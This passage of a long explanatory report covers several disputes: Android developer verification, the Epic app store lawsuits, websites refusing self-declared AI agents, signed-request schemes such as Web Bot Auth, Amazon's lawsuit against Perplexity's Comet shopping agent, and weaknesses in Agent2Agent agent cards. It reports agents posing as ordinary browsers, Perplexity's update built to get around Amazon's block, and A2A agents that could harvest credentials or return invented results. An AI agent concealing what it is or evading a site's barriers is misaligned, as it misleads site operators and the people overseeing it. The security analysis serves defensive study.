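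Google lets developers who are willing to cooperate register several keys for one package name, which could include F-Droid's, and authorise a store to handle the registration. This doesn't help with an app whose author has lost interest or refuses to give a name. F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux warned in 2025 that the rule would create a "choke point" and could end the project "as we know it today", according to TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*. The project was still going a year later, though the requirement had not reached its users by then. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a complete rewrite of its app.

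In February 2026, more than 30 organisations, including F-Droid, the Tor Project and the Free Software Foundation, signed an open letter to Google, published by the software company Nextcloud (2026). They object that Google would be policing channels in which it has no role, and that one unexplained decision could shut a developer out of all of them. They argue that Android already protects users well enough by isolating apps from each other, warning about sideloading and scanning for malware. They are too confident in these defences, because a caller can easily persuade somebody to ignore a warning. Google says that scammers even persuade victims to turn off Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, and it now prevents users from doing so during calls. The signatories' stronger argument is that Google has not shown why it needs a worldwide register of developers to deal with this problem.

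Developers under sanctions may be unable to register, so Google exempts phones in sanctioned countries from the check. A programmer in such a country can still share an app with neighbours, but relatives abroad can install it only through the advanced flow.

The register itself is a danger to people who fear a government. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance, in a country where distributing it could lead to prosecution. Google replies that it uses the information only to verify developers and register their apps, and that those who prefer anonymity can use limited distribution or the advanced flow. Google doesn't say in that reply what it would do if a court or ministry demanded a name. An app for dissidents also needs more than 50 users, and many of them will not want to go through the advanced flow, which takes a day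 and involves the phone's developer settings.

EFF also worries about pressure to block particular apps. Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, at least partly because of threats from the US government, and Google soon removed similar apps. Android users could still install such an app from elsewhere. Once registration is universal, Google could make the app hard to install from any source by withdrawing registration.

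### Safety rules and commissions

Apple and Google have traditionally taken up to 30% of what users spend on digital goods inside apps. A rule that blocks unsafe app stores also blocks stores that would charge less, so courts have had to separate the two effects.

In August 2020, Epic, the maker of the game Fortnite, added its own payment option to avoid the commissions. Apple and Google removed the game, and Epic sued them both. Apple defended its control over distribution largely on security grounds, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted in 2021 that security was a legitimate reason for that control. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 2023, noting that Apple's closed system gave buyers an alternative to Android's open one. That reasoning becomes weaker as Android adds its own restrictions.

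Epic did win an order that Apple let apps send customers elsewhere to pay. Apple responded by charging a 27% commission on those purchases and showing a full-screen warning to users who followed a link to pay elsewhere. In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred the commission. Her ruling quotes an Apple employee saying that "external website" suited the warning because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, but decided that a total ban on commissions went too far and sent the case back to determine what Apple could charge.

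Google did worse in court, although its system was more open. A jury found in December 2023 that it had an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution and payments. Judge James Donato then ordered it to carry rival stores inside Google Play and give them access to Play's catalogue. He allowed Google to screen those stores and their apps for safety, but Google would have to prove that any challenged requirement was strictly necessary. Any fee for the screening had to reflect Google's actual costs. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in July 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend it that October. A month later, Epic and Google proposed a settlement with lower commissions and a programme that would let users easily install rival stores registered with Google.

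Google announced developer verification while it was still fighting Donato's order, and EFF suggests that registration could become a new way to protect Google's app store. Google would be able to see what competitors' developers are working on and refuse them, much as browser makers can refuse a certificate authority. The $25 fee is too small to be the motive. EFF and the open letter describe what Google could do with this power but give no case of Google using registration against a rival.

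The European Union's Digital Markets Act takes a similar approach to Donato's. Since March 2024, it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, but it permits safety measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple still identifies every developer there and checks every app for malware and fraud through notarisation, a lighter review that doesn't apply all of the App Store's rules. At first, Apple also charged developers who accepted its new terms €0.50 for each user's first install in a year, beyond the first million. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, not for notarisation.

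Epic needed an Apple developer account to open its own store under the new law. Apple closed the account in March 2024, calling Epic "verifiably untrustworthy" and citing its past breach of contract and its chief executive's public criticism of Apple's plans. Apple restored the account two days later, after the Commission asked for an explanation.

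## Websites that refuse self-declared AI agents

In October 2026, about one in five popular websites refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User but served the same visitor when it called itself Chrome. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this by changing only the visitor's name. OpenAI's software uses the name ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page for a ChatGPT user. Anyone else can use the same name, so a website needs better evidence to identify its visitors.

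Websites have practical reasons to ask whether a visitor is automated, because bots can slow a site down and raise its costs. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has reported that bots make up about 35% of its traffic, according to Rescorla and Barnes (2026) in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*.

### Names, addresses and signatures

Software that requests a web page normally sends a line of text, called the User-Agent, that names the program. The sender can write anything there. Even an honest agent may give a browser's name, because some sites use the name to decide how to display a page.

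An operator can help sites verify its agents' declared name by publishing the internet addresses they use. If a visitor calls itself ChatGPT-User, the site can check whether the request came from an address on OpenAI's list. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that this suits large companies better than small ones because dedicated addresses are expensive, take expertise to set up and may carry a bad reputation from an earlier owner. A small operator usually rents servers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses, so a site can learn little from an address about who is using it.

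The third method is a digital signature on each request. A draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, is the main proposal in Web Bot Auth, an IETF project to let automated visitors prove who they are to websites. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the web. Card networks also use signed requests to recognise agents that make purchases.

### One signed request

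Suppose the dental practice's agent wants to read a price list at gloves.example. The agent's operator owns the domain agent.example. Under the draft, the exchange goes like this:

1. The operator generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on agent.example.
2. The agent prepares its request and chooses what to sign. It must include the shop's domain, the directory's address, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
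3. The agent signs these with the private key. It adds three lines to the request, containing the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the directory's address.
4. The shop's server fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and finds the key that the request names.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. It keeps a copy of the directory, so it can check the agent's next request without fetching the file again.

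Unlike the verifier in the earlier glove seller example, the shop doesn't send a challenge first. This saves time, but a thief who copies a signed request can reuse the signature until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If the agent signs only the shop's domain, the thief can use the signature to request any page on the site. The agent can prevent that by also signing the page's location, and the shop can demand a fresh signature.

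A stolen private key is more serious. The operator can remove the matching public key from the directory, but a shop will accept the stolen key until its own copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The draft includes no way to revoke a key sooner.

A valid signature verifies only a key and a domain, not who operates the agent, whether it has permission, or how it behaves. Meunier and Major's draft is also not designed to stop whitewashing, because it "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

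A signature doesn't even show that the visitor uses AI, because an ordinary script can send requests under an agent's authenticated identity, as Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*. This could matter to a service that welcomes agents but not scripts, which can submit junk in bulk without paying to run a language model. Xu and Li propose giving the visitor a short passage and a question that is easy for a language model but hard for a simple program. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using 1,647 tokens (the units of text that models process) on average. A correct answer is evidence that a language model took part, but a swindler's agent can answer just as well.

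Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025, and IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists April 2026 as the date for sending the specifications to the steering group that approves standards. Meunier and Major's proposal became an official working group draft only on 1 September 2026, and the group had not sent it to the steering group by then. Some websites and agents already use the method.

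### The same visitor under different names

Chen and colleagues began with the 10,000 most popular web domains. They excluded those that did not serve a page to Chrome and merged domains with the same name, such as one search engine's 137 country versions. This left 4,705 sites, and from each they took the homepage and up to two other pages.

They requested each page 18 times within a minute or two, three times as Chrome and once under each of 15 other identities. They used the same software and network connection throughout. They counted a request as refused if it returned an error, a block page or nothing within 25 seconds, provided all three Chrome requests for that page succeeded. They counted a site as refusing if it refused at least one page.

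Sites refused ChatGPT-User in 21.2% of cases and Firefox in 0.5%. The researchers also invented a research bot that no site could have heard of, and 5.7% of sites refused it. They then repeated the test on a sample of less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million:

| Declared name | 4,705 popular sites | 2,047 less popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fetchers that act for a user (ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User) | 17.7–21.2% | 7.8–10.9% |
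| Crawlers that collect training data for AI | 25.3–27.8% | 19.7–22.1% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 3.5% |

When the researchers returned four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred, so the refusals were not random faults. Refusal rates were lower from a home connection (16% for ChatGPT-User) and from a data centre (12%), but those visits covered only the homepages of a smaller sample.

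A website's refusal can mislead the agent's user. Chen and colleagues gave six open AI models either the normal page or the block page, then asked them to summarize it and answer a question about what the site offered. Another model judged that the block page led to a materially different answer in nearly every case. The test used only 38 refused pages.

Sites altered the content for AI names in only 3.2 to 4.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the unknown bot. However, one major news publisher served every AI name a page with a bank's advertising copy that browsers and Googlebot did not receive. A site that can recognise an agent can therefore try to influence it without the agent's user easily noticing.

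### Where the refusals come from

Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai handle traffic between visitors and 49% of the sites. Those sites produced 75% of the refusals, about three times as many per site as the other sites.

Among sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a general suspicion of automated visitors. Among sites behind Cloudflare, only 0.9% refused the unknown bot but 27% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests rules that block particular AI bots by name. Less popular sites behind Cloudflare refused GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, 25% of the time, but ChatGPT-User only 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a default rule against training crawlers. An outsider cannot tell whether a site's owner chose the rule or left a setting unchanged.

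Websites customarily publish such rules in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages automated visitors should not access. But 88% of the refusals of user-directed fetchers came from sites whose file did not exclude them, and 62% of the sites whose file did exclude a fetcher served it anyway. An operator that checks robots.txt will therefore often be wrong about which sites will serve its agent, and it may have nobody to appeal to if it does not know who set the rule.

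### Anthropic's own fetcher

A website might refuse a visitor that calls itself Claude-User because it doesn't want Anthropic's agents, or because it doesn't believe the visitor is one. To test which, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real fetcher gives the same name but connects from an address on Anthropic's published list.

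Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the pages. It declined to fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%. Most of the original refusals were therefore responses to an unproven claim to be Anthropic's agent. Chen and colleagues treat their refusal rates as an upper limit on how often sites would refuse the real fetcher.

They conclude that signed requests would let any operator prove what it is without owning addresses. Their experiment supports only part of this, because the sites recognised the fetcher by its address and the researchers did not test signatures. They also tested only the fetcher from Anthropic, a company that websites have heard of. If an unknown developer signs its requests correctly, the site learns only that they come from an unknown developer. The site may let that agent in, but the 77% figure doesn't show that it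 would.

### The cost of giving an honest name

When software that sites had refused under an AI name identified itself as Chrome instead, 61% of the refusals disappeared. In the remaining cases, the sites objected to something other than the name. A rule against AI names penalises agents that declare themselves and misses those that pose as ordinary browsers. If more sites adopted such a rule, more operators would have a reason to stop declaring their agents, and sites would know less about their visitors.

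The 61% figure probably overstates the penalty for honest small operators. The researchers were falsely using OpenAI's and Anthropic's names, so every site that refused those names was refusing an impostor, though a harmless one. An honest small developer would give its agent its own name, so the nearest comparison is the unknown research bot, which 5.7% of popular sites refused. That is still more than ten times the rate for Firefox. If the developer leaves in place python-requests, the default name of a common programming tool, 23% of sites refuse the agent.

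Large companies can also have trouble proving an honest name. An agent that runs in the user's own browser connects from the user's home or office, so its operator cannot vouch for it with a list of company addresses. A signature could help such an agent, but few agents signed their requests when Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed 30 widely used ones:

| Practice at the end of 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
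|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable name and addresses | 7 |
| Use a name like Chrome's | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the one that signed. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some agents may disclose more than is documented. Only four developers sent substantive comments on the entries.

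A site that admitted only signed agents would have refused 29 of these 30 if it could have recognised them as agents, but in practice it would have missed many. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven browsing agents against Cloudflare's detection, which blocked only one.

Some companies argue that an agent should not have to declare itself. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow robots.txt. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

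In their draft, Meunier and Major do not support refusing visitors just for not signing. They explain that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or hiding anything. If a site cannot complete a check, for instance because the operator's directory is offline, they advise it to record the visitor as "unverified" and weigh that with other information. Only a signature that fails the check counts as "invalid".

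### What a shop gains by refusing

Chen and colleagues did not measure how much harm the refusals prevented. For a shop, the break-even rule suggests that amount depends on what the visitor wants to do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 50 page visits by honest agents leads to an order that earns the glove shop $20. An honest visit is then worth 40 cents on average. If a junk visit costs the shop a tenth of a cent in computing, the shop should serve every unverified agent unless more than 99.75% of their visits are junk. It can handle heavy traffic by limiting how many pages each visitor can request.

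The calculation changes at the checkout. If a dishonest agent that reaches the payment page costs the shop an average of $100 in stolen goods and bank charges, and an honest order still earns $20, the shop should refuse unknown agents' orders once more than one in six agents reaching that page is dishonest. It therefore makes sense to let unknown agents read prices but ask for better evidence, or a safer form of payment, before accepting an order.

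Many shops do not make this distinction. Popular shopping sites refused user-directed fetchers in 29% of cases and travel sites in 37%, although the researchers only requested public pages. Some may fear that competitors will copy their prices, which would make a junk visit cost more than the example assumes. A news publisher has a better case for refusing at the first page, because it earns money from people who see its advertisements or subscribe, and someone who reads an agent's summary of an article may do neither. In Chen and colleagues' study, 3.9% of the refusals of AI names were requests for payment.

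### Cloudflare as verifier

The glove shop is unlikely to run these checks itself. An intermediary can fetch an operator's directory once and use it for thousands of customers. It sees how an agent behaves across many sites, so it can notice a pattern that one shop would miss. It can also update its rules for all its customers at once when an operator's key leaks.

Cloudflare runs two programmes of this kind, Verified Bots and Signed Agents. According to Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an operator must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and show that its agent generates enough traffic. Cloudflare removes an agent from the list if its traffic stops and restores it when the traffic resumes. Nemethi accepts that this vetting keeps the label trustworthy and that Cloudflare's customers benefit from it immediately.

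Nemethi objects that Cloudflare becomes the "arbiter and on-ramp" for agents. Cloudflare helps write the method of proof, decides who appears on its list and sells the filter that uses the list. A minimum traffic requirement is especially hard on newcomers, because an agent that sites refuse will struggle to generate traffic. The website that published Nemethi's article also has an interest, since it now advertises a "Department of Machine Verification" for agents.

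Similar worries came up at the Web Bot Auth group's November 2025 meeting. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor feared that the project's only effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers" while sites and undeclared bots kept fighting as before. Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to manage well and wanted the group to focus on well-meaning independent operators with little money. She also doubted that identity was a good substitute for behaviour. John Levine, who co-wrote the DMARC specification for email, said the problem closely resembled spam, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades of development.

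Meunier replied at the meeting that he and his colleagues also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. His draft with Major answers the criticism more fully. Any operator with a domain can publish a key and start signing, without applying to Cloudflare or already having a relationship with the site. The site can then check the signature itself and decide what to do. Meunier is also working on a common format for describing agents, in IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026). This format could make it easier for other organisations to keep lists that compete with Cloudflare's.

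This is a good defence of the protocol, but Nemethi's complaint is mainly about the list. As with email, anybody can authenticate easily, but a few large companies still decide how much weight authentication carries. The working group cannot settle this, because its charter excludes assigning reputations to bots. The charter does require the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the effects on the openness of the web. Sites themselves could reduce Cloudflare's power by treating presence on its list as a reason to admit an agent, but not absence as a reason to refuse one.

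### Proving membership without giving a name

Some agents have good reasons not to identify themselves. Gillmor gave the example of a bot that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, might use to see the prices a shop shows to anonymous people. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger, another participant, said it would be a bad outcome if the group's work let a site do this.

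Rescorla and Barnes propose a method that would protect such a bot from being singled out. The bot registers with an organisation they call an anchor, which checks whatever its policy requires, such as a registered company or a $100 payment, and issues a signed credential. When the bot visits a shop, it proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential from that anchor without revealing which credential it is. The shop, or a company acting for it, then gives the bot a pass for a limited number of requests. The proof also contains a code that stays the same for that shop during a set period, so the bot cannot use one credential to collect several passes.

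The shop can limit each bot's traffic and reject anchors with poor standards, but it cannot block Consumer Reports without blocking everyone else who registered with the same anchor. This arrangement resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-only names, except that the shop cannot link one visit to the next.

Because of that privacy, the shop cannot keep a record of a particular bot's conduct or ban it by name. If registration is cheap and applicants are poorly checked, one operator can obtain many credentials, which is a Sybil attack. The shop might still recognise a bot by its internet address. The IETF (2026) gave this proposal and Meunier and Major's equal time on the agenda for its July 2026 meeting, but only Meunier and Major's had become a working group draft by September.

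Anonymous credentials also leave gatekeepers in place. Rescorla and Barnes expect bots to need a small number of widely accepted anchors, and they suggest that a large company carrying traffic for many sites could act as one. Such a company could refuse to register a bot, which would then need another anchor that the same sites accepted.

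## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the agent in its Comet browser was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Perplexity had probably not broken the main US law against hacking. It was the first appeals court to consider how that law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But the ruling does not require Amazon to serve such agents, and a month later Amazon blocked one made by Meta.

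### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer, like any browser, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose the manager of the dental practice is logged in to the practice's Amazon account and asks the Assistant to find gloves. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site that the practice's browser then carries out. Amazon's servers exchange messages only with that browser, not with Perplexity's servers.

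Amazon therefore knows a lot about the agent's principal, including the practice's delivery address, payment details and past orders. It doesn't know whether a person or an agent is clicking, or which company operates the agent. Amazon wanted Comet to disclose this in its User-Agent line. Perplexity declined to add the information, which would also have let Amazon block the Assistant.

### The suit and the injunction

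Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents off the site about a year before the suit. Perplexity agreed, but sent agents back when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that Amazon says was designed to get around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on 4 November.

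Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

The suit relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

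Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claims and granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains that she followed Facebook v. Power Ventures. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in 2016 that Facebook could shut another company out of its systems even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data they had collected.

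The order never took effect, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note. Two Ninth Circuit judges had suspended it by 17 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

### Who accesses Amazon's computers?

At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. On 4 August, the three-judge panel, which included Tung, used a different analogy and set aside the injunction.

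The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The judges read "whoever" as referring to a person, and they regarded the Assistant as a tool, however advanced. They concluded that the user was the person using it to enter Amazon's computers, because the user's browser sends every request to Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and returns instructions, but the judges did not consider that entering Amazon's servers.

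This let the judges distinguish Amazon's case from the Facebook case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The court in the earlier case had also mainly considered whether Power Ventures had permission, and had largely assumed that the company itself was accessing Facebook.

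The judges added that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If shopping through Comet without Amazon's permission were hacking, Comet's users might be committing a crime too, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this.

The court rejected the claim under California law for much the same reason. This part of the ruling is less convincing because California's law defines access more broadly, as McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The law also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause such access, even though they pass through the user's browser.

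Amazon also failed to persuade the court that it would suffer serious harm without an injunction. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The judges thought users who had chosen the Assistant would blame it for a bad purchase, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). They also found that Amazon had limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk.

### How far the ruling goes

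The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The case then went back to the lower court.

The result might differ for other agents, such as those that Cooley mentions whose developers control them more closely or whose servers contact the website directly. Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine exactly what each developer does for its users. He warns that a developer could become legally responsible by crossing an "undefined and currently invisible line".

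According to Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, the distinction also gives companies a strong incentive to run agents through users' browsers and devices. But websites cannot recognise such agents by their operator's IP addresses, so the ruling may encourage a design that makes verification harder.

### What Amazon can still do

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

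On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon alleges the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. If Amazon could show that those servers do contact Amazon directly, it would disprove the main factual basis for the August ruling.

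Constantin notes that Amazon is now relying on contract law. The appeals court said in a footnote that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray adds that a breach of those terms can support claims for breach of contract, unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property).

A breach-of-contract claim can succeed after an anti-hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was probably not hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ. But hiQ was itself bound by the agreement. The customers whose accounts Comet uses have accepted Amazon's terms, but Amazon may have to prove that Perplexity did too. Amazon could pursue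 its customers instead, but it has little to gain from suing people who want to buy from it.

Blocking agents is quicker than suing their developers. On 20 September, people who sent Muse, Meta's assistant, to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Amazon may not always be able to do this, and Perplexity's update in August 2025 shows how quickly a developer can respond to a barrier. The appeals court did not decide whether getting around a barrier could violate other laws.

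Instead of refusing agents, Amazon could, for example, let any agent compare products but ask the customer to confirm each order through a separate app. A hijacked agent could then fill a basket but not spend the customer's money, and Amazon would not need to know who operated the agent.

### The case for identification

An agent that misreads a page or follows planted instructions can do damage inside a logged-in account. A flaw in Perplexity's system could affect many customers at once. Amazon could respond faster if it knew which visits came from Comet, but it would need something like a signed request to verify that a visit labeled as Comet's is genuine.

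The two companies disagree about how safely Comet handles customers' data. Chesney found evidence that Comet had sent private account data to Perplexity's servers, while Perplexity says that it stores users' login details locally, according to LexisNexis. In November 2026, Comet users filed a separate class action alleging that a setting to control access to their browsing history does not work, as Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. If the allegation is true, users have reason to distrust Comet, but making it identify itself to shops would not fix the setting.

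Advertising is another reason for agents to identify themselves. Advertisers pay to reach people, but they may end up paying for views or clicks by software if an agent looks like a person. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could leave their visits out of advertisers' bills without refusing the agents, so this argument supports a duty to identify an agent but not a right to exclude it.

Amazon argues more broadly that a shop may choose its business partners. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Comet less well than it fits an app that lists restaurants on its own menu and takes orders there, because Comet's user buys directly from Amazon while logged in to their own Amazon account.

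### The agent as the user's tool

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. The company told the appeals court that the Assistant acts no differently from a person using a browser. EFF, the digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The judges wrote that EFF's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". After the ruling, EFF said that large companies too often use the CFAA to "bully upstarts and innovators".

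This is a strong argument against treating Perplexity as a burglar, but it doesn't show that a tool may conceal what it is. Firefox is also its user's tool, and it normally identifies itself to websites. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be responsible for the Assistant's mistakes and any breach of Amazon's terms.

A better reason for Perplexity to resist identification is that Amazon would probably use it to exclude Comet. Amazon has already excluded agents that identify themselves. According to Modern Retail (2025), it added rules to its robots.txt file against ChatGPT-User and the crawler behind OpenAI's search engine. OpenAI's researchers estimate that the two help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. Amazon also complained that Meta's Muse did not identify itself, but it asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service altogether. TechSpot's *Amazon is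 blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI.

### A shop with its own agent

Amazon competes with the agents it refuses. In May 2026, it began putting its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar by default (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Its Buy For Me tool lets customers shop across brands within Amazon's app. In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue if agents replaced human shoppers.

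Advertising revenue could distort a rule for admitting agents, as an invented example shows. Suppose Amazon earns $4 from an order and another $2 from advertisements that the customer sees while shopping. An order through a rival's agent earns only the $4. Amazon then earns more by refusing the agent if more than two-thirds of the agent's customers come back to shop on the site themselves, even if every agent is honest and never makes a mistake.

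If a small glove shop with the same margins refused and only one customer in five came back, it would earn an average of $1.20 instead of $4. Refusing honest agents is therefore most profitable for shops that customers feel they can't do without, and refusals by those shops also do the most harm to a new agent.

Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere. A useful test would be whether it admits a rival's agent that names its operator, signs its requests and asks the customer to confirm each order. Refusing such an agent would be hard to justify on security grounds unless Amazon could identify a remaining danger that its own assistant does not pose.

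The appeals court did not decide whether competition law requires Amazon to admit such an agent. It said an injunction would "impair consumer choice", but only when weighing whether an order under the anti-hacking laws would serve the public interest. US law generally lets a company choose whom to deal with, though a monopolist has somewhat less freedom. A rival would have to show that Amazon has monopoly power and that its refusal harms competition, not just the rival. In Epic's case against Google, the judge limited Google's freedom to refuse rival app stores, but only after a jury had found an illegal monopoly.

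## Agent cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

Amazon knows the customers whose agents shop on its site because they have accounts. An agent hiring a stranger's agent usually has much less information. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), it starts with an agent card, a short file in which the other agent's operator describes what the agent can do. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could give each other work. Two months later, it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

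### How one agent hires another

Suppose the dental practice's agent wants another agent to check insurance claims before the practice submits them. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The practice's agent gets the web address of a candidate. A2A does not specify how, so the address may come from a person, from the agent's settings or from a registry that lists agents.
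2. The agent fetches the candidate's card from a fixed place on that site, /.well-known/agent-card.json.
3. The agent's software puts the card's text into the model's prompt. The model reads it and decides whether to hire the candidate.
4. If the card asks for a login, the practice's agent logs in by a method that the card lists.
5. The practice's agent sends the task. The hired agent may ask for more information, then returns a result or reports that it has failed or declined.

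Version 1.0.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for a card and requires eight of them, including the agent's name, a description, a list of skills and the address that accepts requests. The operator writes the description and skills in ordinary language. The name of the company behind the agent, the login methods and the signature are optional.

If the practice's agent fetches the card directly from claims.example over HTTPS, the site's certificate already shows that the card came from that domain, so a signature adds little. A signature is more useful when the card arrives through a registry, or when an intruder has taken over the website but not the signing key.

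The login in step 4 mainly protects the hired agent by identifying its client. It doesn't show the client whether the hired agent can check insurance claims.

A2A deliberately hides an agent's reasoning and tools from its clients. This protects trade secrets, but *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients then cannot tell what a hired agent does with their data. The paper finds 11 weaknesses in the specification that would remain even if everyone followed the rules and used every optional safeguard, including signed cards.

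The protocol does not check the list of skills on an agent's card. An agent could offer to check claims, receive patients' records and return invented results without breaking the protocol's rules. Identity also does not carry over when a hired agent passes work on. The next agent sees only the intermediary, not the dental practice that hired it, so a dishonest intermediary can collect login credentials that other agents send through it. Lotfi and colleagues reported the identity problem to the protocol's maintainers and are working with them on a remedy.

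### The cards on the open web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards on 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. The search could not reach agents on companies' private networks, so the count understates A2A's use. Still, an agent searching the open web for unfamiliar agents to hire would have found few.

Two people independently read every card. They agreed on 300 and discussed the other ten, which were all on the border between benign and suspicious, until they settled on a label. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

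These labels describe only the text of the cards, because nobody hired the agents to see how they behaved. A fraudster can publish an ordinary card, and an honest business can publish one that counts as suspicious, since the researchers' list of manipulations includes unsupported boasts such as "industry-leading".

### Why a signed card can mislead

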